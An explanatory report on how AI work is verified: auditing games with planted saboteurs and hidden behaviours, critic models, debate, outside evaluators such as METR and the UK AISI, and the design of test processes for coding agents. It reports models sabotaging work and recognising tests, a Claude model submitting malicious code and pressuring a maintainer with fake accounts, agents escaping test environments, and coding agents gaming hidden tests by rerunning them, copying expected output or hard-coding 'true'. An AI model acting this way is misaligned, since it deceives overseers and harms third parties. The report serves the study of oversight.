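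The agents' success depended on being able to search the model's training data and examine its internal workings. Sheshadri and colleagues also summarise another auditing game, in which people who could only send inputs to a model and read its outputs failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

In *AuditBench*, however, the agent did best with tools that only send inputs and read outputs, provided that a second model generated a wide variety of inputs. The best of these tools raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internal workings helped mainly with the models that were easier to audit. Success also depended heavily on the method used to train the hidden behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

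Agents sometimes reached the wrong finding despite good evidence. One hidden behaviour was to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents misread it as sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but coming up with the right one is hard. Chen and colleagues found the same when models wrote answer keys.

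A human reviewer can still add a lot to an automated audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's own work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with the models. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, while the automated auditor's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

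The automated auditor had usually detected the sabotage in individual conversations. But it averaged its scores and summarised its findings over thousands of conversations, many of which showed minor misbehaviour, and this obscured the crucial examples. Bowman found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores. An average is a poor way to report a search for failures, because the search may be meant to find a single serious case.

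The saboteurs in this experiment were not trained to hide what they did, so a model that conceals its behaviour would probably be harder to catch. Some models also detect that they are being tested, so Anthropic has released an addition to Petri that makes the tests more realistic by using the instructions and software from a model's real deployment.

Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) applies automated auditing to models with no planted flaw. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs across 17 simulated work settings that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. Many of these cases came from overeagerness to pursue a goal or play a role. Because the researchers chose settings that encourage sabotage, the figure doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

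### Critics that find errors and invent them

A language model can also raise objections to a single piece of work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that models OpenAI had trained to criticise code caught more bugs than people paid to review it, but also invented some. Teams of a person and a critic model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer.

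Recent estimates of how often critics report problems that don't exist vary widely. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reported that models often judge correct code to be wrong, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. Farrag repeated the work with six newer models in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), and required each model to explain any rejection and propose a fix, much as an adversarial reviewer does.

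Under the original scoring, Farrag's reviewers rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct. But many of those labels were unreliable. For one benchmark, the original software had never run the tests meant to confirm them. Even after an audit, Farrag found inputs that exposed defects in 79 programs labelled correct. With corrected labels, the reviewers wrongly rejected 5.9% of correct programs when asked for an explanation and a fix, compared with 3.7% when asked only for a verdict. They missed about 1% of the buggy programs either way. The fix gave the developer something to test, and when the reviewers rightly rejected a program, it passed the tests 93.1% of the time.

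The programs were short and their requirements mostly clear. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) used harder material, 110 faulty functions that had already passed the tests visible to the model that wrote them. A critic from a different company than that model's flagged 10.7% of them in one reading and 30.0% in at least one of eight readings. Over the eight readings, it also flagged 16.0% of correct functions.

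Critics from three model families missed 57 of the faulty functions completely. Two model raters judged that in 44 of those cases, the specification did not determine the behaviour that the hidden tests required. Some of those requirements may have been arbitrary.

Dong also added a sentence to the critic's instructions telling it to find what the visible tests did not cover. This raised the share of faulty functions it flagged by 30.9 percentage points, but it also raised the share of correct functions it flagged by 20.7 points, so somebody has to check the findings. It isn't clear that the extra objections improved the code, because the share of functions that passed the hidden tests after one revision did not reliably increase.

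Critics did better on fabricated research results. A program that compared every number in a report with the files behind it caught all 49 reports that contradicted their files. It caught none of the 25 reports whose false results also appeared in their files. The model critic flagged 23 of those 25.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) had twelve models review hardware code in matched pairs of correct and buggy designs. According to Farrag's summary, all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. *RTLReviewBench* recommends asking for the reasoning before the verdict and treating each explanation as a claim that still needs checking.

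### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their judges. In early experiments, debate helped when only the debaters could read the source text, but results were mixed when the judge could read it too.

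Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a simpler form of debate in which one model proposes a solution and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. This improved the judge's decisions for three of five pairs of models, compared with hearing only the proposer. Judges in those three pairs accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, judges mostly summarised what the critic said, and debate did not help. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first statement brought no measurable improvement, so one independent critique provides most of the benefit without them.

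People may gain more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Hearing from a single adviser did not help. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

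### Assigned and sincere dissent

Models in a debate usually argue for whichever side the researchers give them, as does a person whose manager appoints them devil's advocate against the group. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether such a person is as useful as someone who really disagrees. In one condition the group knew that the advocate believed the assigned position, in another it knew that the advocate rejected it, and in a third it did not know the advocate's view. A sincere dissenter led to more and better solutions than the advocate did in any of the three conditions.

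Sincere dissenters might argue better than people assigned to dissent, so researchers comparing the two have to control what they say. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which people discussed how much compensation to award someone, with the other members' arguments preprogrammed. One member argued for a high award, and participants were told either that this was the member's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked for it. The arguments were identical, so any difference in the participants' thinking had to come from their beliefs about the speaker. In an earlier study that Nemeth and colleagues cite, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held.

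One explanation is that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, whereas they can't properly argue with someone who is pretending (*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Behavioral Scientist).

This research measured how well a group thinks, and improving that is only part of the purpose of an adversarial review. An input that crashes a program does so whether or not the reviewer who submitted it was sincere. Sincerity probably matters more when the reviewer decides what to look for and when the group decides whether to take a vague worry seriously. For the discharge instructions, the hospital would do better to recruit a carer who has had trouble with such leaflets than to ask a developer to imagine being a carer. A model told to object resembles the assigned advocate, but these experiments did not involve models.

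### When the reviewer finds nothing

A reproducible failure proves that a problem exists, but a search that finds nothing may only mean that the reviewer missed it. How reassuring such a result is depends on the reviewer's detection rate, *d*, which is the chance of finding the flaw if it is there. Let *p* be the probability, before the review, that the model has the flaw. If the reviewer never reports a flaw that doesn't exist, the probability after a clean report is

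*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose *p* is 30%. The *AuditBench* agent had an average detection rate of 35.5% when it only asked questions. At that rate, a clean report lowers the probability to 22%. At the best tool's rate of 58.0%, the probability falls to 15%. A clean report from a reviewer who detected 90% of such flaws would lower it to 4%.

An average detection rate can be misleading because some flaws are much easier to find than others. When it only asked questions, the same agent found the behaviour about animals in 94% of runs. On one group of models, it found a hidden bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. With the same starting probability of 30%, a clean report would leave a 3% chance that the model has the animal behaviour and a 29% chance that it has the bias. Repeating a search also helps less than *d* suggests, because failures are correlated.

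Small experiments also leave the detection rate uncertain. Bowman caught all three saboteurs, but an auditor who detects only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty.

Researchers can estimate a detection rate by planting errors, as in the auditing games, but the estimate strictly applies only to errors like the planted ones. It may also be too high for a real review. The *AuditBench* agent knew that every model had something wrong with it and could submit ten guesses. A red team examining a new product doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has to decide when to stop looking.

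## Outside evaluators and who sets their scope

An outside evaluator is an organisation, separate from the developer, that tests or audits an AI system. How much a report that finds no problems is worth depends on what the evaluator could examine, and the developer often decides that. The developer may also choose the evaluator, agree on the questions, grant access to the model, set the deadline and decide how much of the result to publish. Any of these decisions can bring the developer's own criteria back into a check that was supposed to be independent of them.

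IEEE distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. An evaluator gives up some technical independence if it starts from the developer's list of dangers. It lacks managerial independence if the developer sets the scope or can withhold the findings, and financial independence if it depends on the developer's fees.

### What the developer can decide

Suppose the developer of the hospital's discharge instructions hires an evaluator to repeat the developer's three checks. The evaluator could do this honestly and well without asking about the old tablets in the cupboard. Asking a broader question wouldn't help if the developer supplied only notes about patients with no earlier prescriptions.

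The choice of evaluator matters even when every available evaluator is honest. Suppose that a model has a 30% chance of having a certain flaw, and that three firms would detect it with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%. A clean report from the strongest firm lowers the chance of the flaw to 8%, while one from the weakest lowers it only to 26%. Readers who don't know how good each firm is can't tell which report is stronger evidence.

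Control over publication can do similar damage. If three firms each detect the flaw half the time, a clean report from one firm chosen in advance lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to 18%. If the developer instead hires all three in confidence and publishes any clean report it gets, a flawed model has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one, assuming the firms' misses are independent. The published report then lowers the chance of a flaw only to 27%. Announcing each evaluation before it starts would remove most of the developer's advantage, because readers could ask what happened to the other two.

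The table compares METR's work with three other arrangements: tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a 2025 exchange in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and an audit by a paid firm.

| Arrangement | Who writes the criteria | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR reviews a developer's risk report | The developer makes the case for safety, and METR decides what to challenge | The invitation, the internal evidence and the redactions |
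| METR assesses several developers | METR | Whether to stay in, and which non-public facts to release |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | Access to the model without its usual safeguards |
| Exchange between rivals | Each company, for the other's models | Whether to take part, and which safeguards to relax |
| Paid auditor | Often a professional body | The choice of firm and much of the scope |

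### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work or otherwise act against their intentions. METR (2026) reviewed the report at Anthropic's invitation. According to the full review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of an internal team's review, and answered more than two dozen questions.

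METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed mainly about the alignment assessment, the tests Anthropic had used to look for unwanted behaviour. METR pointed to some minor misbehaviour the tests had missed and suspected there might be more. It also thought the model might have recognised some of the tests as tests, which would weaken the results.

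METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. An outside review before release would have lacked that evidence and might have reached a more cautious verdict, even with the same documents and access.

In a second review, METR (2026) examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that its models up to and including Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its model was being used, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

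In a small survey, a single missing answer can matter. Suppose a company asks twenty employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and nineteen say no and one leaves the question blank. If the company reports twenty noes, it hides the one answer that might have been a yes. Even the nineteen noes are weak evidence. If 15% of all employees would say yes, a random sample of nineteen would contain no yeses about one time in twenty.

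METR also found a gap in the argument itself. Anthropic had not considered how AI could add to the danger by greatly accelerating AI research before it could automate the work completely, and better evidence about full automation would not have filled that gap.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, for reasons that were not in the report. By then METR had its own evaluation results, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Someone who heard only that METR had endorsed the conclusion would not learn that Anthropic's argument for it had failed review.

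Because the developer writes the first draft in such a review, the evaluator may overlook what the draft leaves out, as the mechanics did when they saw a shortened fault tree. An expert can still notice an omission, as METR did in its comment about accelerated research. But this kind of review works best for finding weak steps in an argument.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's redactions. It considered how much was hidden, whether the hidden material was important, whether the stated reasons were sound, and whether the company had fairly balanced secrecy against the public's interest in transparency. This gives outsiders some assurance about passages they can't read, though they have to trust METR's judgment.

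Someone also has to ask for a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report. It had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* in the newsletter thezvi (2026).

### A pilot with four developers

METR had more control in a pilot exercise that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored AI.

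METR organised the evidence by means (what agents could do), motive (whether they might try it) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would stop them). It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR chose these questions and wrote the conclusions. Because it assessed whole companies rather than single products, it could examine models that the public had never used.

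The companies could not veto the public report, and METR calls this a "meaningful improvement" on earlier arrangements. But each company could withdraw at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information, and METR would not have told anyone, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. Each company could also redact or anonymise information about itself. METR explicitly noted a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to the conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgment.

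METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that this influenced the design of the pilot and which redactions it challenged. A reader commented beneath the report that the "evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR also says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, though a customer or regulator might find them useful.

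Money is only part of this dependence. According to its website, companies give METR access and tokens (free use of their models) for its evaluations, research and engineering. An evaluator that charged no fee would still lose much of its work if developers stopped cooperating. METR stands by its conclusions, and its disclosures let readers take the dependence into account. It thinks future assessments need clearer rules about what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

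### What employees may tell an evaluator

An evaluator that relies on official documents learns mostly what the company thought to write down. Talking with staff can reveal problems the documents leave out, but it can also expose confidential information. This tension became public on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

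*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

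Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company can have good reason to restrict what its staff tell an evaluator, especially about security or unreleased products. But if employees can't tell which conversations are allowed, they may stop volunteering information, and the evaluator will depend more on what management chooses to provide. A written agreement could name the staff an evaluator may contact and the subjects they may discuss without asking for approval each time.

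### A government, a rival and a paid auditor

The UK AI Security Institute doesn't depend on a developer's fees, and it writes its own tests. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute describes a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

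The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. When the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said it would be harmful. A test that only asked for the model's opinion would therefore have been misleading. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes it harder to know how they would behave in ordinary use.

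*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic's own account, calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and the model reached a stranger's project. An evaluator who is free to design such a test is also responsible for containing it.

Rival developers have the expertise to test each other's models and a motive to look hard for problems. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. OpenAI responded that GPT-5, which it had released since the tests, was substantially better at resisting misuse.

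In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's own reasoning models declined less often but gave more wrong answers. Whether declining so often is a fault depends on what a user needs, but a company that mainly measures wrong answers could easily overlook how often its models decline.

Each company knew its own models better than its rival's, so neither treated the results as an exact comparison. Rivals can also benefit from exaggerating each other's faults, or from going easy on each other in the hope of the same treatment. Publishing both sets of results makes this easier to spot, but a third organisation would still need the test materials to check for it.

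The American accountants' institute, AICPA, and a company called AIUC now offer a service for AI agents that combines a SOC 2 examination, which assesses how a company protects its customers' data, with certification under AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the technical side includes new tests every quarter. The criteria come from outside the developer, but in a SOC 2 examination the client can choose whether to include subjects such as privacy and availability. A paid auditor can therefore apply an outside standard to a scope that the client has narrowed.

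Desai, who heads the audit firm Schellman, describes a hypothetical case in which an auditor finds a serious security weakness and the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the scope. The auditor then has to report the weakness to someone who can act on it, even though the developer is paying. An auditor who also helped design the controls has a further conflict of interest, because a bad report would criticise its own earlier work.

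### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, it calls for four layers of control:

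1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. They should also prevent a model from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

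The accord, as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), gives the outside evaluator the narrow task of assessing whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so the accord requires verification but not validation. If a company's controls were not designed to detect sycophancy, an auditor could truthfully report that they all worked as intended. The accord requires every company to cover certain areas, but the companies will meet to update the standards themselves.

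Desai complains that the accord also does not explain who is qualified to make these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with reviews of very different quality. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the wording of the accord supports her complaint. Wheeler (2026) similarly objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Brookings Institution) that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

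Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. The text allows that laws might follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

Following an executive order of 2 June 2026, the federal government set up a separate, voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems and kept it confidential. Government reviewers may well use criteria that the developers did not write, but nobody outside the process can tell what those criteria omit or whether they include invented requirements. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework.

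### State laws and the European Union

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 have made evaluation a larger part of AI regulation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). California's law, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire any.

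In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites research suggesting that the law's scope was too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behaviour. Because the legislature wrote the specification, even a perfectly independent auditor would have been bound by its omissions.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it can evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). According to Tech Policy Press, the code of practice accompanying the EU's AI Act also specifies when developers need an independent assessment.

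On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's powers. If they are right, the Commission could be unable to examine the stage at which these failures occurred, even with full financial and managerial independence from the developers.

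### Who should choose and pay the auditor

The Federation of American Scientists wants the US Congress to create a clearinghouse between developers and auditors. Developers that opted in would pay fees into a common fund, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each job. Auditors would have to meet minimum standards to gain accreditation, and a government body would oversee the audit firms.

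The fund and the assignments address the dependence that METR describes, because a developer could not reward a lenient auditor with more work or choose the weakest one. In the earlier example, a firm chosen at random from the three would have a 50% chance of detecting the flaw, compared with 20% for the firm that a developer might prefer. But the fees are optional, so the developers with the most to hide could stay out unless customers, insurers or the law gave them a reason to join.

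To support its case, the Federation claims that AI safety currently depends "entirely" on evaluations by developers or by vendors they select. This is overstated, since the UK institute is neither. The Federation also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so it proposes government oversight of private auditors rather than a single government tester.

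interface, a European think tank, proposes something similar for the EU. The EU's AI Office would accredit evaluators, and the Office and member states would support them with grants and competitions. Accreditation is also meant to reassure developers that an evaluator will protect their commercial secrets. Desai would add disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on the quality of auditors' work, and wants every report to state what the auditor did not examine.

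None of these measures determines who writes the questions. An accredited auditor with secure funding could still check only the controls the developer lists. To protect technical independence, the clearinghouse would have to let auditors add their own questions and give them enough access to answer those questions.

### Secrecy, cost and immature methods

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Details of a model's safeguards could help an attacker, and information about an unreleased model could help a competitor. METR's work shows that an evaluator can see such material and publish its conclusions without revealing it, though the public then has to trust both the evaluator and its account of what was redacted.

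Desai warns that an expensive process could exclude small developers and recommends matching the requirements to the risk. Tech Policy Press points out that many evaluators are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess, so requiring more audits could increase that dependence unless someone other than those companies paid for the audits.

Qualified people are scarce too. The British science and technology department's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists quality, skills and access to information among the main obstacles. METR advises or works with several public bodies, including the UK institute and the European AI Office. Sharing expertise like this is efficient, but if METR overlooked a type of danger, several apparently separate checks might overlook it as well.

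The methods are still unreliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. It is also hard to predict how people will use a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. The Center still thinks outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in other kinds of expertise. But it warns that a badly designed assessment system could ignore the most important causes of harm, or protect AI companies more than the public.

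Common standards for accrediting auditors would make reports easier to compare and would expose auditors who did very little. But if every accredited auditor used the same immature checklist, they would all miss whatever it left out. A clearinghouse could require a common minimum and reserve part of each audit for questions the auditor chooses without consulting the developer.

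## How to design a verification process

A company doesn't need to hire an outside evaluator to separate the people who write a specification from the people who judge the result. Suppose a firm that sells subscription software wants a coding agent to write its billing module. The specification covers the price of each plan, the tax rate and plan changes during a month. A customer who changes plan pays, or gets back, the difference in price for the remaining days, so moving from a $30 plan to a $60 plan halfway through the month costs another $15.

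### One billing module, step by step

1. The head of finance writes half a page on the purpose. Customers should pay what they agreed to pay, exactly once, and the accounts should match the money received.
2. A product manager turns this into the specification.
3. A support agent who handles billing complaints and an accountant who closes the books each write their own criteria, before any code exists. They work separately, from the purpose statement and their own records. The support agent remembers customers whose payment went through although the confirmation got lost, and writes that they must not pay again.
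4. The product manager compares these criteria with the specification and adds the rules it lacks. A tester turns the criteria into cases with exact dates, amounts and expected results, and keeps the cases secret.
5. The coding agent writes the module from the expanded specification.
6. The tester runs the secret cases, and the accountant reads a sample of invoices.
7. The head of finance settles any dispute about what the module should do, and the product manager records the decision in the specification.

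The agent gets every rule but none of the test cases. For example, it is told that nobody may pay twice, but not that the tester will lose the confirmation of a $15 payment on 16 June. Keeping the rule secret as well would mostly test whether the agent could guess it. Before the first run, the tester should also try the cases on a few invoices that the accountant has worked out by hand, because a known-correct result that fails a case reveals a wrong expected value.

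Some failures will still come from flaws in the specification. Suppose a customer with a half-price discount upgrades halfway through the month. The correct charge in the accountant's test case is $7.50, but the module charges $15 because the specification doesn't cover whether discounts carry over. The firm might reasonably want either, so only the head of finance can decide.

| Finding | Ruling | What changes |
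|---|---|---|
| A lost confirmation leads to a second $15 charge | The module breaks a written rule | The code |
| A discounted upgrade costs $15, not $7.50 | The specification left out discounts | The specification, then the code |
| A subscription that began on 31 January has no renewal date in February | The specification left out short months | The specification, then the code |
| A case fails invoices that list tax before the discount | Nobody needs that order | The case |

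If the firm only repaired the code, the next agent to work on the module would start from the same gaps. Sometimes an instruction also needs rewording. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) describes a tool that extracts a specification and tests from an existing web application so that a coding agent can rebuild it. GPT-6 Astra built one part and stopped, because it took an instruction about the order of work to mean that it could not continue while any test was failing. In a later randomised test, agents stalled in all five runs with the original sentence, all five with a paraphrase, and none of the five with a clearer version.

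### Who may see what

Each person or model in the process should see what the job requires and nothing that would steer the result.

| Role | May see | May not see | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria writers | Purpose, complaints, accounts | The code, or the specification until they finish their lists | Another person's list would narrow theirs |
| Coding agent | Specification, its own tests | Secret cases and their error messages | It could write code that fits only those cases |
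| Coverage reviewer | Purpose, secret cases | Specification | It might excuse a gap that both share |
| Fairness reviewer | Specification, secret cases | Code | It has to judge from the coding agent's position |
| Judge of invoices | Purpose, invoices | The agent's explanation and other verdicts, until the judge has recorded one | A fluent explanation is persuasive |
| Head of finance | Everything | – | Somebody has to work out which part is wrong |

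The two reviewers in the middle of the table come from *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a Meta benchmark in which an agent builds a whole program from a written specification. One review agent compares the hidden tests with the original program, without reading the specification, to check that the tests cover the main functions and don't depend on internal details. The other compares the tests with the specification, without access to the original program. If it could read the original code, it might mistake a detail there for something the specification required. It looks for tests that depend on a choice the specification leaves open. When it finds one, the team either writes the choice into the specification or loosens the test to accept any reasonable answer.

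Other models then attempt the task, and another reviewer examines each failure using the specification, the test, the error and the new code. Ding and colleagues repeated this audit on the finished benchmark, with four models each attempting all 186 tasks once. The reviewer attributed at least one failure to the task itself in 29 of the 744 attempts (3.9%), and 16 of those attempts would have passed without such failures.

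The reviewer, Claude Opus 5, was also one of the four models, and Ding and colleagues warn that it may have misattributed some failures. Since it looked only at failures, it could not find tests that accepted bad code. The team also didn't run the same process without the barriers, so we can't tell how much the barriers contributed to the low figure.

The table's last restriction concerns people who read AI work. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that a programmer working alone has to understand a system before changing it, but a reviewer can approve a plausible change while wrongly believing they understand it. People who rely on automated advice are also less likely to notice problems the automation missed, such as a missing error handler. An accountant who works out what a customer owes before looking at the invoice is less likely to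 make either mistake.

### How an error message gives away the answer

Hiding the test files from a coding agent isn't enough if the agent can still run them. Fawcett gave agents a small website to rebuild and held back the test for one page. That page's text was in the test file but not in the specification. The instructions allowed agents to run the test once, at the end. In seven of the nine valid runs, the agent ran it five or more times and passed. In the other two, the agent ran it once, as instructed, and failed with placeholder text on the page.

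The failure message printed the whole sentence that the test expected, so an agent could copy it into the page without opening the file. The detector meant to catch cheating missed this in eight of the nine runs because it searched only for the name of the test folder.

Fawcett then added the missing sentence to the specification, and all eight valid runs in a new batch passed. In October 2026 Fawcett replaced the report and withdrew several of its claims, noting that this repair had left the agents with access to the test. They still ran it two to five times. The specification needed the sentence because nobody could have inferred it, but Fawcett also needed to remove the agents' access to the test.

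Written instructions and software blocks can both fail. In another of Fawcett's trials, an agent looked at the held-out tests early, wrote four files that only those tests required, and passed all twelve. The released tool also had a script meant to stop agents from building pages that had no tests, but it crashed every time, so it never stopped them. The billing firm should therefore keep its secret cases on a machine the agent can't reach, and have someone try to access them before relying on this setup.

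The agent still needs to learn what went wrong. For the lost confirmation, the tester could report that the module can charge a customer twice after a communication failure, but leave out the date, the amount and the raw error. The agent then has to look for every way this could happen.

### A team that hides its scenarios

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person AI team at StrongDM, which makes software that controls access to company systems. The team's rule is that people neither write nor review code. Its coding agents soon took shortcuts, such as writing a function that just returned "true" to pass a narrow test, and they could also rewrite any test stored beside the code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. A model judges what fraction of the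 runs through these scenarios would probably satisfy the user.

The software that the agents write works with services such as Okta and Slack, so StrongDM's AI team also had agents build working copies of those services. The team ran thousands of scenarios an hour against the copies. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, reports that the copies and simulated users were already working when he visited in October 2025. He compares the hidden scenarios to testing by an outside quality team. According to a note he quotes from the copies' creator, the team aimed to make each copy fully compatible with popular public software written for the real service, which gave the copies a criterion from outside the team.

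These accounts show that a small team built such a system and was willing to use it for security software. They don't give defect rates or compare the method with ordinary review, and McCarthy doesn't explain what feedback the agents get when a scenario fails. The scenarios may also share the specification's omissions because, according to StrongDM's company blog, the same people define both what the system should do and the scenarios it must handle. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* adds that models judge work by similar models, and that no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score.

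Factory, which sells coding agents, has published a comparison of a similar design with a single agent (Luan, 2026, *What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks*). The comparison used 24 hard tasks from ProgramBench, a program-rebuilding benchmark. The single agent did everything and decided when it had finished. In the other design, a validator wrote a large set of checks before the work began, and the implementer never saw them or their raw results. An orchestrator rejected invalid findings and passed the rest to the implementer as general directions, such as a list of commands that were still missing.

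The median score on the benchmark's hidden tests rose from 56.7% to 89.3% with Claude Fable 5 (Claude Opus replaced it on six tasks), from 45.1% to 75.4% with Kimi K3, and from 48.6% to 66.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's scores fell on a few tasks, however. On the mapping program gdal, Fable's score rose from 36% to 90%, but the run used 14 times as many credits.

Luan argues that the budget did not cause the difference, because every agent working alone chose to stop. But an agent told to keep going might also have improved, and nobody tested the same roles without the barrier. Each result comes from one run. The same model also played all three roles, which probably mattered less here than it would for the billing module, because the original program supplied the right answer for any input.

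### Measuring independence instead of assuming it

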